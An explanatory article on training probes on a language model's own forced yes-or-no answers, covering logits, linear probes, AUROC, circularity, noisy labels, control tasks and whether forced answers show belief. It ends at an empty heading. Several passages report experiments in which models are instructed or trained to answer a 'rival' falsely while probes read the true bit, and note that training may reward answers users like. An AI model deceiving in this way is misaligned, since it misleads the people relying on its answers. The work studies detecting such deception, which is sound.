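# Training probes on a language model's own yes-or-no answers

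## Probes, labels and forced answers

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while reading it. Researchers train probes to learn what information a model holds internally, and since about 2022 much of this work has been about whether statements are true or false. Training a probe requires labelled examples. These usually have external labels, meaning labels that come from people, a dataset or an automatic checker rather than from the model. Experimenters can also ask the model a yes-or-no question about each statement, allow no other answer, and train the probe to predict the model's answers. Those answers are self-labels, and a probe trained on them is a self-labelled probe.

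A self-labelled probe can have the same inputs and formula as an ordinary truth probe, but it is trained to predict the model's answer, which may be wrong. It may also be circular, because it may only reproduce the answers that supplied its labels.

### Hidden states and logits

A language model processes the statement "The city of Paris is in France" as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer before. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

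Models of this type process text from left to right, so a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. Most researchers therefore use the hidden state at the final token, the only position with access to the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, preferred the full stop to the last word because hidden states at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word. For example, sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

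After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the current position into a score for every token that could come next. These scores are logits, and a larger logit means a more probable token. Suppose the text about Paris continues with "Is this statement true? Answer Yes or No." Only two logits now matter, and their difference is the margin:

margin = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

The margin is the Yes logit minus the No logit, so logits of 14 and 11 give a margin of 3. The forced answer is the token with the higher logit, which is Yes when the margin is positive and No when it is negative. If every other token is ruled out, the probability of Yes is 1 / (1 + e^−margin), or about 95% for a margin of 3. Some papers instead give the log-odds, log P(Yes) − log P(No), which equals the margin because the normalizing term is the same for both tokens and cancels.

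### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe gives each number in the hidden state a weight and adds up the results. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, the probe first subtracts the average hidden state of the training set, μ, from the hidden state h of the statement. It then computes

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The vector w holds the weights, and the function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a statement's hidden state lies along that direction.

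There are two common ways of finding w. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the training labels are as probable as possible under the formula. The difference-of-means method sets w to the mean hidden state of the statements labelled true minus the mean for those labelled false, so it needs no such adjustment.

The logistic regression weights w and the difference of means can point in different directions, and Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which they do. Suppose the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. Statements that vary in the unrelated feature then also vary a little along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel this interference, which may well help it sort the training statements, but w then no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means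 still does if the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements.

In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on the larger LLaMA-2 models, difference-of-means and logistic regression classified about equally well. They differed in steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. Marks and Tegmark used directions trained on statements about cities to steer the 13-billion-parameter model as it assessed false claims about Spanish words. The difference-of-means direction moved the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE 77% of the way to its level for true claims, compared with 13% for the logistic-regression direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap almost vanished (58% against 55%), so difference-of-means does not always have a large advantage.

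The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 2.0 and 0.5, and two false ones 1.0 and −1.0. It ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The calculation doesn't use a cut-off between "true" and "false".

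An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks cases backwards. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like the one about Paris and reached near-perfect AUROC from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. They had picked up a feature that correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones. From the middle layers onwards, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence. Any result about a model's "truth direction" is therefore specific to the layer probed.

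Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes rely on what a model has learned, since a classifier with 4,096 weights might find a pattern in anything. They replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four types of probe on statements about animals. On unseen statements, the probes reached an AUROC of between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the model's trained weights, which shows that the probes were reading something the model had learned.

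### Truth probes before self-labels

The early work drew on three other sources of supervision. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, used the model's output directly in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They let a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model gives to the "True" option is called P(True), and measuring it requires no probe. With a few worked examples in the prompt, their largest model, of 52 billion parameters, gave usable probabilities, and answers to which it gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without examples, the values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Later authors, such as Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, compute P(True)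 from the two answer tokens alone by normalising their probabilities, which gives the same value as applying the function σ to the margin.

Some months later Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to do without both labels and model outputs. Their motive was that a model trained to imitate people, or to please them, may output falsehoods that its raters cannot detect. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question twice, for example "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". It records the hidden state of each version and subtracts the average of all the Yes versions from the one and the average of all the No versions from the other, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word comes last. The probe then assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training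 minimises the sum of two penalties:

- (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1
- min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is zero when one of them is 0

Without the second penalty, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything and be perfectly consistent. Neither formula includes truth, so any other feature that flips between the paired answers would satisfy both equally well. The penalties also do not determine which end of the direction means "true"; in their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used the more accurate of the two readings. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate when the cut-off was adjusted so that half came out positive, and logistic regression with external labels was 83.7% accurate.

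The work that followed in 2023 used external labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics and trained a small non-linear network on the hidden states, always testing it on a topic absent from its training data. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. They also asked OPT-6.7b, a model released by Facebook, whether sentences were true. It tended to answer "true", and even with labelled examples in the prompt and a correction for that tendency, it was right only about 54% of the time. Marks and Tegmark then moved to linear probes and deliberately simple statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", to separate how a model represents truth from how much it knows. Their data and the logistic-regression recipe are still used, for instance in *Pre-training interventions,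 ex post facto* (2026).

A probe trained on external labels can still fail to detect truth in general. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe correctly classified 82% of unseen items from that dataset but only 54% on average across eight others. Forcing the model to choose between the words "correct" and "wrong" gave 63% accuracy in both settings. Training the probe on more than 40 datasets at once recovered much of the lost accuracy.

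### The self-labelling procedure

Self-labelling combines the question from P(True) with the probe from the work on external labels. The steps are as follows.

1. Collect statements and append the same yes-or-no question to each: "The city of Paris is in France. Is this statement true? Answer Yes or No."
2. Run the model and read off the logits for Yes and No at the position where the answer would begin.
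3. Store the forced answer (1 for Yes, 0 for No) or the margin itself.
4. From the same run, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position.
5. Fit a linear probe that predicts the stored answer or margin from the hidden state.
6. Test the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting.

Step 3 can store either the model's answer or its margin. Margins of 0.1 and 8 both become Yes, so storing only the answer discards how strongly the model favored it. Storing the margin keeps that information and makes the fitting an ordinary regression, but it also keeps any general preference the model has for one answer word or for the option listed first. *Represented but misread* (2026) accounts for option order by averaging the log-odds of "True" and "False" over both orders.

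The token position in step 4 matters more. The hidden state at the full stop after "France" comes before the question, and since the model reads from left to right, it is identical whether or not a question follows. The hidden state just before the answer contains everything the model is about to use in choosing between Yes and No. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared probes at different positions while models judged whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. A difference-of-means probe with external labels had an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer, 0.812 after the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", and 0.818 immediately before the verdict. The AUROC rose after the question in all fourteen combinations of model and dataset. Some of the information the probe uses therefore appears only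 after the question is asked. This makes probes at later positions stronger, but circularity is also hardest to rule out there. An experimenter who wants to predict the answer ahead of time has to use an earlier position. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains its probes only on hidden states of the input, before the model has generated anything.

In step 6, "unseen" should mean more than a different sentence. If "Paris is in France" is in the training set and "Paris is in Spain" is in the test set, the probe may do better on the second because Paris appeared in training. Jang and colleagues keep all wordings of one question in the same group, and Azaria and Mitchell hold out whole topics. The experimenter must also decide what to score the probe against, because a self-labelled probe can do well on one measure and badly on another. Its AUROC against the model's answers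 on new statements measures how well it predicts those answers, and its AUROC against external labels measures how well it tracks the truth.

| Supervision | Example | Where the target comes from | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| External labels | Azaria and Mitchell; Marks and Tegmark | People, a dataset or a checker | Whether the statement is true |
| Consistency of paired answers | Burns and colleagues | No labels; the two versions must get opposite scores | Truth, by way of its logical structure |
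| P(True) | Kadavath and colleagues | No probe; the probability comes straight from the output | The model's confidence that an answer is true |
| Self-labels | One variant in Jang and colleagues | The model's forced answer or margin | What the model answers |

### Why train on the model's own answers

The most obvious reason to train a probe on a model's own answers is that they take less work to collect than external labels. To obtain external labels, Azaria and Mitchell compiled tables of cities, elements, animals, inventions and companies. They also had two people check a separate set of scientific facts, and discarded 48 that either annotator questioned. A self-label comes from the same model run that produces the hidden state, so labeling ten thousand more statements requires no additional annotators.

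Self-labels can also be collected for questions that have no external labels. Nobody can look up the correct answer to "Would you rather do task A or task B?", but a model will answer if it is limited to two options. Self-labels can also be collected for claims that no available expert can check, which is the situation Burns and colleagues had in mind.

The third reason to train a probe on the model's own answers is that a researcher may want to study the model's judgments, including its mistaken ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model's decisions from the correctness of its answers. The model decides whether to refuse a question or make up an answer, so its hidden states must encode that decision somewhere. Correctness is a relation between the output and the world, which the model need not represent. In the experiments, hidden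 states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best prediction from features of the prompt.

Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that places the town of Tiztoutine in Niger, when it is in Morocco. Suppose a model, asked whether the sentence is true, answers Yes with a margin of 2. The external label is 0 because the sentence is false, and the self-label is 1 because the model answered Yes. The same hidden state therefore serves as an example of falsehood in training an externally labelled probe and as an example of acceptance in training a self-labelled one. If the model processes the sentence much as it processes the one about Paris, the externally labelled probe has to separate two sentences that the model does not separate. It will either fail on this item or find some other cue, such as the obscurity of the town. The self-label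 avoids this conflict, but a self-labelled probe that correctly gives the sentence a high score does not detect that it is false.

A forced answer does not necessarily reveal what the model "really" holds to be true. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that a model asked about its beliefs probably produces a reasonable answer in line with its training, rather than looking up an internal record of them. Answers can also be too inaccurate to learn from. Self-labels from OPT-6.7b, at 54% accuracy, would have been close to noise as a guide to truth. Newer models can do much better. On the same dataset, Haller and colleagues found that P(True) from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with six examples in the prompt, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96, as did the linear and non-linear probes.

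That improvement makes self-labels more usable but also harder to tell apart from external ones. If a model answers 95% of the statements correctly, the two sets of labels differ on only 5% of them, and probes trained on either will tend to look alike. Only the statements that the model gets wrong can show which labels a probe has learned to predict. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains one of its probes to predict a model's Yes-or-No verdict on whether a program is correct, but uses only programs where that verdict is right, so the verdict and the external label are identical throughout the training data.

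## What theory says about circularity

A self-labelled probe is certain to succeed at one point in a language model, because the model computes its answer there with the same kind of formula the probe uses. Probes on other hidden states have no such guarantee, so their successes are more informative. How much we can learn about truth from them depends on why the model makes mistakes.

### The margin is already a linear probe

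After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state, a step called normalisation, and multiplies the result, h, by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, with that token's row as the weights. If w_Yes and w_No are the rows for the two answer tokens, then

margin = w_Yes · h − w_No · h = (w_Yes − w_No) · h = u · h

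The vector u is the difference between the two rows and is the same for every statement. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) state in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that if the model may choose only between the two answer tokens, its answer depends only on the sign of u · h. A linear probe on h with weights u and a cut-off at zero therefore reproduces every self-label, regardless of what the statements are about or how many the model gets wrong.

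Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096. Let the Yes row be (2, 1) and the No row (1, −1), so u = (1, 2). Four statements might then give the following results.

| Statement | h | Yes logit | No logit | Margin | Forced answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 7 | 2 | 5 | Yes | True |
| B | (2, −2) | 2 | 4 | −2 | No | True |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 | −2 | 1 | Yes | False |
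| D | (−2, 0) | −4 | −2 | −2 | No | False |

An experimenter who has stored the margins can find the weights (a, b) from statements A and B alone. They give the equations 3a + b = 5 and 2a − 2b = −2, whose only solution is u, with a = 1 and b = 2. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, 4,096 sufficiently varied statements would determine u in the same way. Stored answers constrain the weights less than stored margins do. For example, the weights (1, 3) give the right sign for all four statements but the wrong sign for a hidden state of (5, −2), where u gives a margin of 1. As statements are added, fewer directions other than u fit all the answers.

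In this example, the first number in h is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. A probe trained on external labels could classify all four correctly from that number alone. The self-labelled probe recovers u and agrees with the model on all four statements, but it is correct on only two. The hidden state contains the information about truth, but the forced answer combines it with the second number.

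Villuri and colleagues describe the path from hidden state to margin to answer as a chain in which information about the truth can be lost at each step but never gained. The margin reduces thousands of numbers to one, and the answer keeps only its sign. In real models the loss at the first step can be small. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether conclusions followed from premises, and measured how far apart valid and invalid conclusions lay along u. In the model with 0.6 billion parameters, the separation was 75% of that along the best direction a probe could find. In the 4-billion-parameter model the two were equal, so a probe that merely recovered u there would rank conclusions about as well as one trained on external labels. (Whether zero is a sensible cut-off is a separate matter.)

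In Llama-type models, the circularity remains even when a probe reads the hidden state before normalisation, as most probes do. Normalisation divides every number in that state by the same positive quantity, which cannot change the sign of the margin, and multiplies each by its own fixed factor, which a probe can absorb into its weights.

The derivation depends on the forced choice. When Villuri and colleagues let the 8-billion-parameter model answer freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither Yes nor No, and the sign of the margin does not describe those responses.

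The model has to learn u, so u is not a neutral readout of the hidden state either. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Pythia-1B saved at different stages of training. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", the version from step 1,000 gave "is" a higher probability than "are". Combining its hidden state with the finished model's unembedding matrix made "are" more probable. Linear probes could already detect from such hidden states whether the subject was plural. A wrong self-label can therefore come from u even when the hidden state contains the information needed for the right answer. This evidence comes from early in training, and the problem may matter much less in a finished model.

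### Which hidden state the probe reads

If the probe reads the same hidden state that produces the answer, a perfect score shows only that the code works. An experimenter might try to fix the test by deleting u, that is, by subtracting from every hidden state its component along u before fitting the probe. This works well in the two-number example. Only each statement's position along the direction (2, −1) remains, which is 5, 6, −3 and −4 for A to D. These values separate true from false perfectly, but they rank the Yes answers above the No answers only half the time, as guessing would.

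A probe can still read the answer after u is deleted, because a real hidden state has thousands of other directions, and many of them may correlate with the answer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this in a game where the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". He trained probes to read the bit, removed the direction separating the two answer tokens, and trained them again. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC went from 0.998 to 0.997. In a Gemma-2-9B model, a probe that had ranked the rival trials exactly backwards still did so after the deletion.

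Changing the answer word is more useful. In the main version of his game, Jayabahu drew two new letters for every trial ("reply L if the value is 0, or K if the value is 1"), so the same letter meant 0 in some trials and 1 in others. The difference between the rows for K and L then predicts which letter the model will output, but has no fixed relation to the bit. A probe that reads the bit in this setup cannot be recovering a single u, but it may still be reading the answer the model is about to give, before that answer is turned into a letter.

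A hidden state from the middle of the model passes through further nonlinear layers before it affects the logits, so the algebra no longer guarantees that a linear probe will succeed. If a probe does succeed at layer 16 of 32, the answer is already linearly readable at that layer. Training a probe at every layer shows roughly where the answer becomes readable.

The layer at which a probe can first read an answer depends on how much work the question requires. In Gemma-2-9B, Jayabahu's probes could read a bit by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. When the model had to work the bit out, for instance by comparing a queue of 74 items with one of 21 under a rule for which result counted as 1, the probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1.000. Poulis and colleagues found a similar ordering with external labels. The truth of simple statements about cities became readable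 in the early to middle layers, while the truth of equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and of claims about how many of five cities are in Germany, became readable much later. If a self-labelled probe succeeds before the model could plausibly have worked out its answer, it is probably reading something else correlated with the answer, such as how familiar the statement sounds.

These probes remain partly circular, because the hidden states they read are part of the computation that produces the answer. Their success usefully shows how early the answer forms, but it doesn't show that the answer reflects anything beyond the response to that one question.

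**Hidden states from another prompt or before the question.** The most informative test takes its self-labels from one prompt and its hidden states from another, or from the end of the statement before any question appears. If a linear probe can still predict the later answer, the model was already computing something the answer depends on. Some function of the text will always predict the answer, since the question is the same each time and the model gives the same output for the same input. The probe's success shows that a linear function of the hidden state is enough, but this means little unless the probe also predicts the answer better than a classifier trained on the text alone.

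Probes are hard to move between prompts because their directions can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. He wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of wording and computed a difference-of-means direction for each. Directions computed from the same wording and different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Although the study was not about truth, difference-of-means truth probes are built in the same way, so a self-labelled probe could also learn a good deal about the wording of its question.

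Results also depend on whether the experimenter keeps the original probe or trains a new one for each prompt. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen variants of its instructions and tested probes on the trials with rivals. Newly trained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a reference prompt and left unchanged, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. Only the unchanged probe tests transfer, because a new probe can learn whatever predicts the labels in its own prompt. But an unchanged probe can fail where a new one succeeds. Directions that had read the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when Jayabahu applied them to the bit the model had to work out, while new probes reached 1.000.

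### Self-labels as noisy truth labels

A self-label can also serve as a truth label that is sometimes wrong. A probe trained on the model's answers can be more accurate than the answers themselves if the errors are of the right kind.

Take 1,000 statements, half of them true, and a model that judges 80% of them correctly. Suppose first that its 200 errors are random with respect to the hidden states the probe reads, with 100 among the true statements and 100 among the false. The statements labelled Yes are then 400 true ones and 100 false ones, and those labelled No are the reverse. Write μ_T for the mean hidden state of the true statements and μ_F for that of the false ones. Because the errors are random, the mislabelled statements have the same means as the rest, apart from sampling noise, and the difference-of-means direction is

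(0.8 μ_T + 0.2 μ_F) − (0.2 μ_T + 0.8 μ_F) = 0.6 (μ_T − μ_F)

This vector points in the same direction as the one external labels would have given, but it is shorter because the label errors weaken the signal. If that direction perfectly separates true from false and the cut-off is in the right place, the probe agrees with its training labels 80% of the time and with the truth 100% of the time.

Now suppose that the model answers Yes to all 500 true statements and to 200 of the false ones, and that its hidden states represent only those 700 as plausible. Its accuracy is again 80%, but this time the hidden states do distinguish the statements labelled Yes from those labelled No. The probe learns plausibility, so it matches the labels 100% of the time and the truth 80% of the time. More statements of the same kind would not help, because their labels would contain the same kind of error. External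 labels would help only if the hidden states also separated the true statements from the merely plausible ones.

Both outcomes follow from a simple identity. Where the probe and the model disagree about a true-or-false statement, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a fraction d of the statements, and the probe is right on a fraction q of those disagreements, then

probe accuracy = model accuracy + d(2q − 1)

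With random errors, d is 0.2 and q is 1, so the probe's accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. With plausible falsehoods, d is 0 and the probe cannot improve on the model. A self-labelled probe that predicts the model's answers almost perfectly therefore cannot be much better or worse than the model at telling true from false. At the final hidden state, d is close to zero by construction, so a probe there cannot be more accurate than the model.

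In this argument, an error counts as random if it leaves no linear trace in the hidden states that the probe reads. This might happen when a later layer corrupts a correct judgment. Every error still has a cause in the computation, because a language model's input determines its logits. The same errors could look random in the hidden states at the full stop but be completely predictable from those just before the answer.

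The probe must also be unable to memorise its labels. With 1,000 statements and 4,096 weights, unconstrained logistic regression can usually fit any pattern of labels, including 200 random errors. The probe would then agree with all its training labels in both cases, and only testing it on new statements would distinguish them.

Real errors seem to be of both kinds. In experiments by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answered 82 of 1,200 questions wrongly. A probe trained with external labels, on logical structures other than the one it was tested on, correctly classified 63.4% of those 82. So the hidden state contained better information than the answer for some of the errors, but apparently not for many others. A self-labelled probe may not recover as many.

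*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compares probes trained to predict the first digit of the model's answer to a sum with probes trained to predict the first digit of the correct answer. Both kinds exceeded 90% accuracy in the deeper layers. The paper attributes this to partial, noisy information about the correct result in the hidden states, which the model does not always turn into output. This explanation is plausible, but the two high scores alone are weak evidence for it, because the two sets of labels are identical whenever the model gets the sum right.

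When the model makes no errors on the training statements, the two kinds of label coincide and produce the same probe. That probe can still score very differently against each kind of label on other data, as Jayabahu's game shows. In the game, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal on trials with an ally and always opposite on trials with a rival. Jayabahu trained probes only on ally trials and tested them on rival trials. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to answer every rival falsely, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.006 as detectors of the true bit and 0.994 as detectors of the prescribed answer, since the two figures must add up to 1.

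Probes trained on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same hidden states. They also had about twice as many training examples, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the two labels. This approach is hard to apply to self-labels, because finding the statements the model gets wrong usually takes external labels.

### Control tasks and causal use

A probe's accuracy can come from the probe's own capacity to learn rather than from anything the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this while studying probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same in every context, and trained the same type of probe on these labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a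 probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, which used random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it did nearly as well on random labels as on real ones. This is a good argument for linear probes, although their 71.2% on the control shows that they memorise a fair amount too.

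*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design because the control gives each word one fixed label, whereas words such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the control a poor imitation of a linguistic task. Later work fits the control to whatever shortcut is available to the probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters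 and 0.263 in a Qwen model with 7 billion.

A comparable control for self-labels would shuffle the forced answers among statements of the same form, such as negated sentences about cities, and retrain the probe. This control is worth running, but it cannot detect circularity. A self-labelled probe at the final hidden state would pass easily, agreeing with close to 100% of the real answers to new statements and about 50% of the shuffled ones. High selectivity shows that the labels can be read from the hidden state, which the derivation of u · h already guaranteed.

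Selectivity also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. At the final hidden state, the model must use it, because it chooses its answer using u · h. At any earlier hidden state, a direction can predict the answer perfectly without affecting it, so testing for an effect requires an intervention. Jayabahu steered the Gemma-2-9B model that always deceived rivals, using the direction that read the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. At the layers and strengths he tested, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

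He also steered a model that had only been instructed to deceive, and measured how often it answered truthfully when the bit was 1. The direction that was good at detecting truth moved this rate between 0.365 and 0.524. The direction trained only on allies, which was much worse at detecting truth on rival trials, moved it between 0.161 and 0.929. A direction's accuracy as a probe therefore did not predict its influence on the answer. One weakness of the experiment is that adding the same vector on every trial may simply push the model towards one answer, whatever the bit is.

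### Whether a forced answer is evidence of belief

Researchers often describe truth probes as reading what a model believes. For a self-labelled probe, that description requires the model's forced answers to be evidence of its beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann have argued against taking this for granted in *Still no lie detector for language models* and, at more length, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). In the second paper, they point out that the usual ways of getting honest answers from people depend on incentives. For example, an experimenter can ask someone to announce a probability x for a claim, then pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone whose real degree of belief is p expects to earn the most by announcing x = p.

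A person can back a stated opinion with a bet, but a language model cannot receive money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. Its training may also have rewarded answers that users like to hear. A forced Yes therefore lacks the backing that a bet provides. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a model's behaviour is almost entirely text, which leaves little else to check its answers against.

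They leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. A common argument against this is that a model only predicts the next word, but in their view that confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people track the truth about many things because doing so helped. A model might likewise track truth because that helps it predict text. Since behaviour is weak evidence and every hidden state can be inspected, they recommend looking inside the model for a representation that plays the role of belief. Using a self-labelled probe is only partly in line with this recommendation, because the probe reads the model's hidden states but its labels come from the model's behaviour.

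Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for such a representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the values a probe decodes should mostly be right on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer, which excludes claims about free will or string theory. A probe can meet this requirement without tracking truth, because on any set of settled facts "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to one set of facts, the accuracy of probes built with Azaria and Mitchell's method fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A self-labelled probe can be more accurate than the model's answers only if it disagrees with them mostly where they are wrong.

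**Coherence** means that rewording a sentence should leave its value unchanged, negating it should reverse the value, and the same method should work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Testing this requires no external labels. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation cannot represent both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true. Coherence is therefore a natural test for self-labelled probes, but a lenient one, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also pass.

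**Uniformity** means that one way of decoding should work across subjects. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, because a probe that needs new labels for each subject can't reveal what a model believes about a new subject.

**Use** means that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output, as a person relies on a belief. In the paper's example, a model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. An experimenter pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation. The direction u meets this requirement only in a very weak sense, because it determines whether the model answers Yes or No. It would not determine the choice between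 an umbrella and a newspaper, which depends on other tokens and other rows of the unembedding matrix.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria and reached a more favourable view. They trained linear probes on the main hidden states and on the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, though coherence was only moderate. Individual heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

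Someone who thinks that belief requires more than the right functional role will not be persuaded, and even a functionalist could doubt that moderate coherence is enough. For example, in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) probed the truth of sentences such as "The children are wet" after premises such as "Four children are playing in some water". The probes responded to relevant premises, as they should, but they often responded to irrelevant ones too. But shifting a premise's hidden state along the truth direction also shifted that of the sentence that followed, which suggests that the models use these directions to draw inferences.

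Even if a model has beliefs in the functionalist sense, a forced answer may not reflect them. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines when models retract a wrong answer they have just given. A probe for the model's belief during generation predicted whether it would retract, and steering along that belief changed how often it did. The same belief often differed from the model's answer to a separate question about the fact. A self-labelled probe trained on those separate answers would have learned to predict them, and could have missed the state that influenced whether the model corrected itself.

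## Biased answers and the choice of threshold

A forced answer can be a bad label even when the margin behind it is informative. The model answers Yes whenever the margin is above zero, but zero may be a poor threshold for separating true statements from false ones. For example, a model that generally leans towards Yes might give true statements margins of around 6 and false ones margins of around 3. It would then answer Yes to all of them, even though the margins separate the two groups perfectly.

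### A model that always answered Yes

Villuri and colleagues found nearly this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the Qwen3 models they tested on logical arguments. They used 30 proof patterns, each 8 to 16 steps long and written in 20 subject areas, which gave 600 sets of premises with a valid conclusion. They paired each valid conclusion with an invalid one that differed by a single edit. Most edits reversed the claim, for example from "is" to "is not". Others swapped two phrases, so the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one. They prompted the model with the premises and one candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO.

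The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. It also answered YES to 503 further invalid conclusions, which Villuri and colleagues generated by fixed rules. But its margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. A logistic-regression probe on the hidden states at layer 18 had a higher AUROC, 0.964, and was right 89.8% of the time.

Villuri and colleagues trained that probe on external labels of whether each conclusion was valid. They could not have trained it on the model's answers, which were all the same. The 0.964 therefore reflects what the hidden states contain and doesn't show how well a self-labelled probe would do. The margin's 0.887 is more relevant to self-labelling, because the margin comes from the model alone and external labels were needed only to score it.

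Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 patterns, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every pattern, so it could not succeed by memorising proofs. But it could use how plausible a conclusion sounds by itself. A probe still reached 0.817 when they removed the premises from the prompt, compared with 0.962 when they kept them. For invalid conclusions that only swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the signal is partly plausibility and partly something the model computed about the argument. The margin presumably mixes the two as well.

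### The offset and its correction

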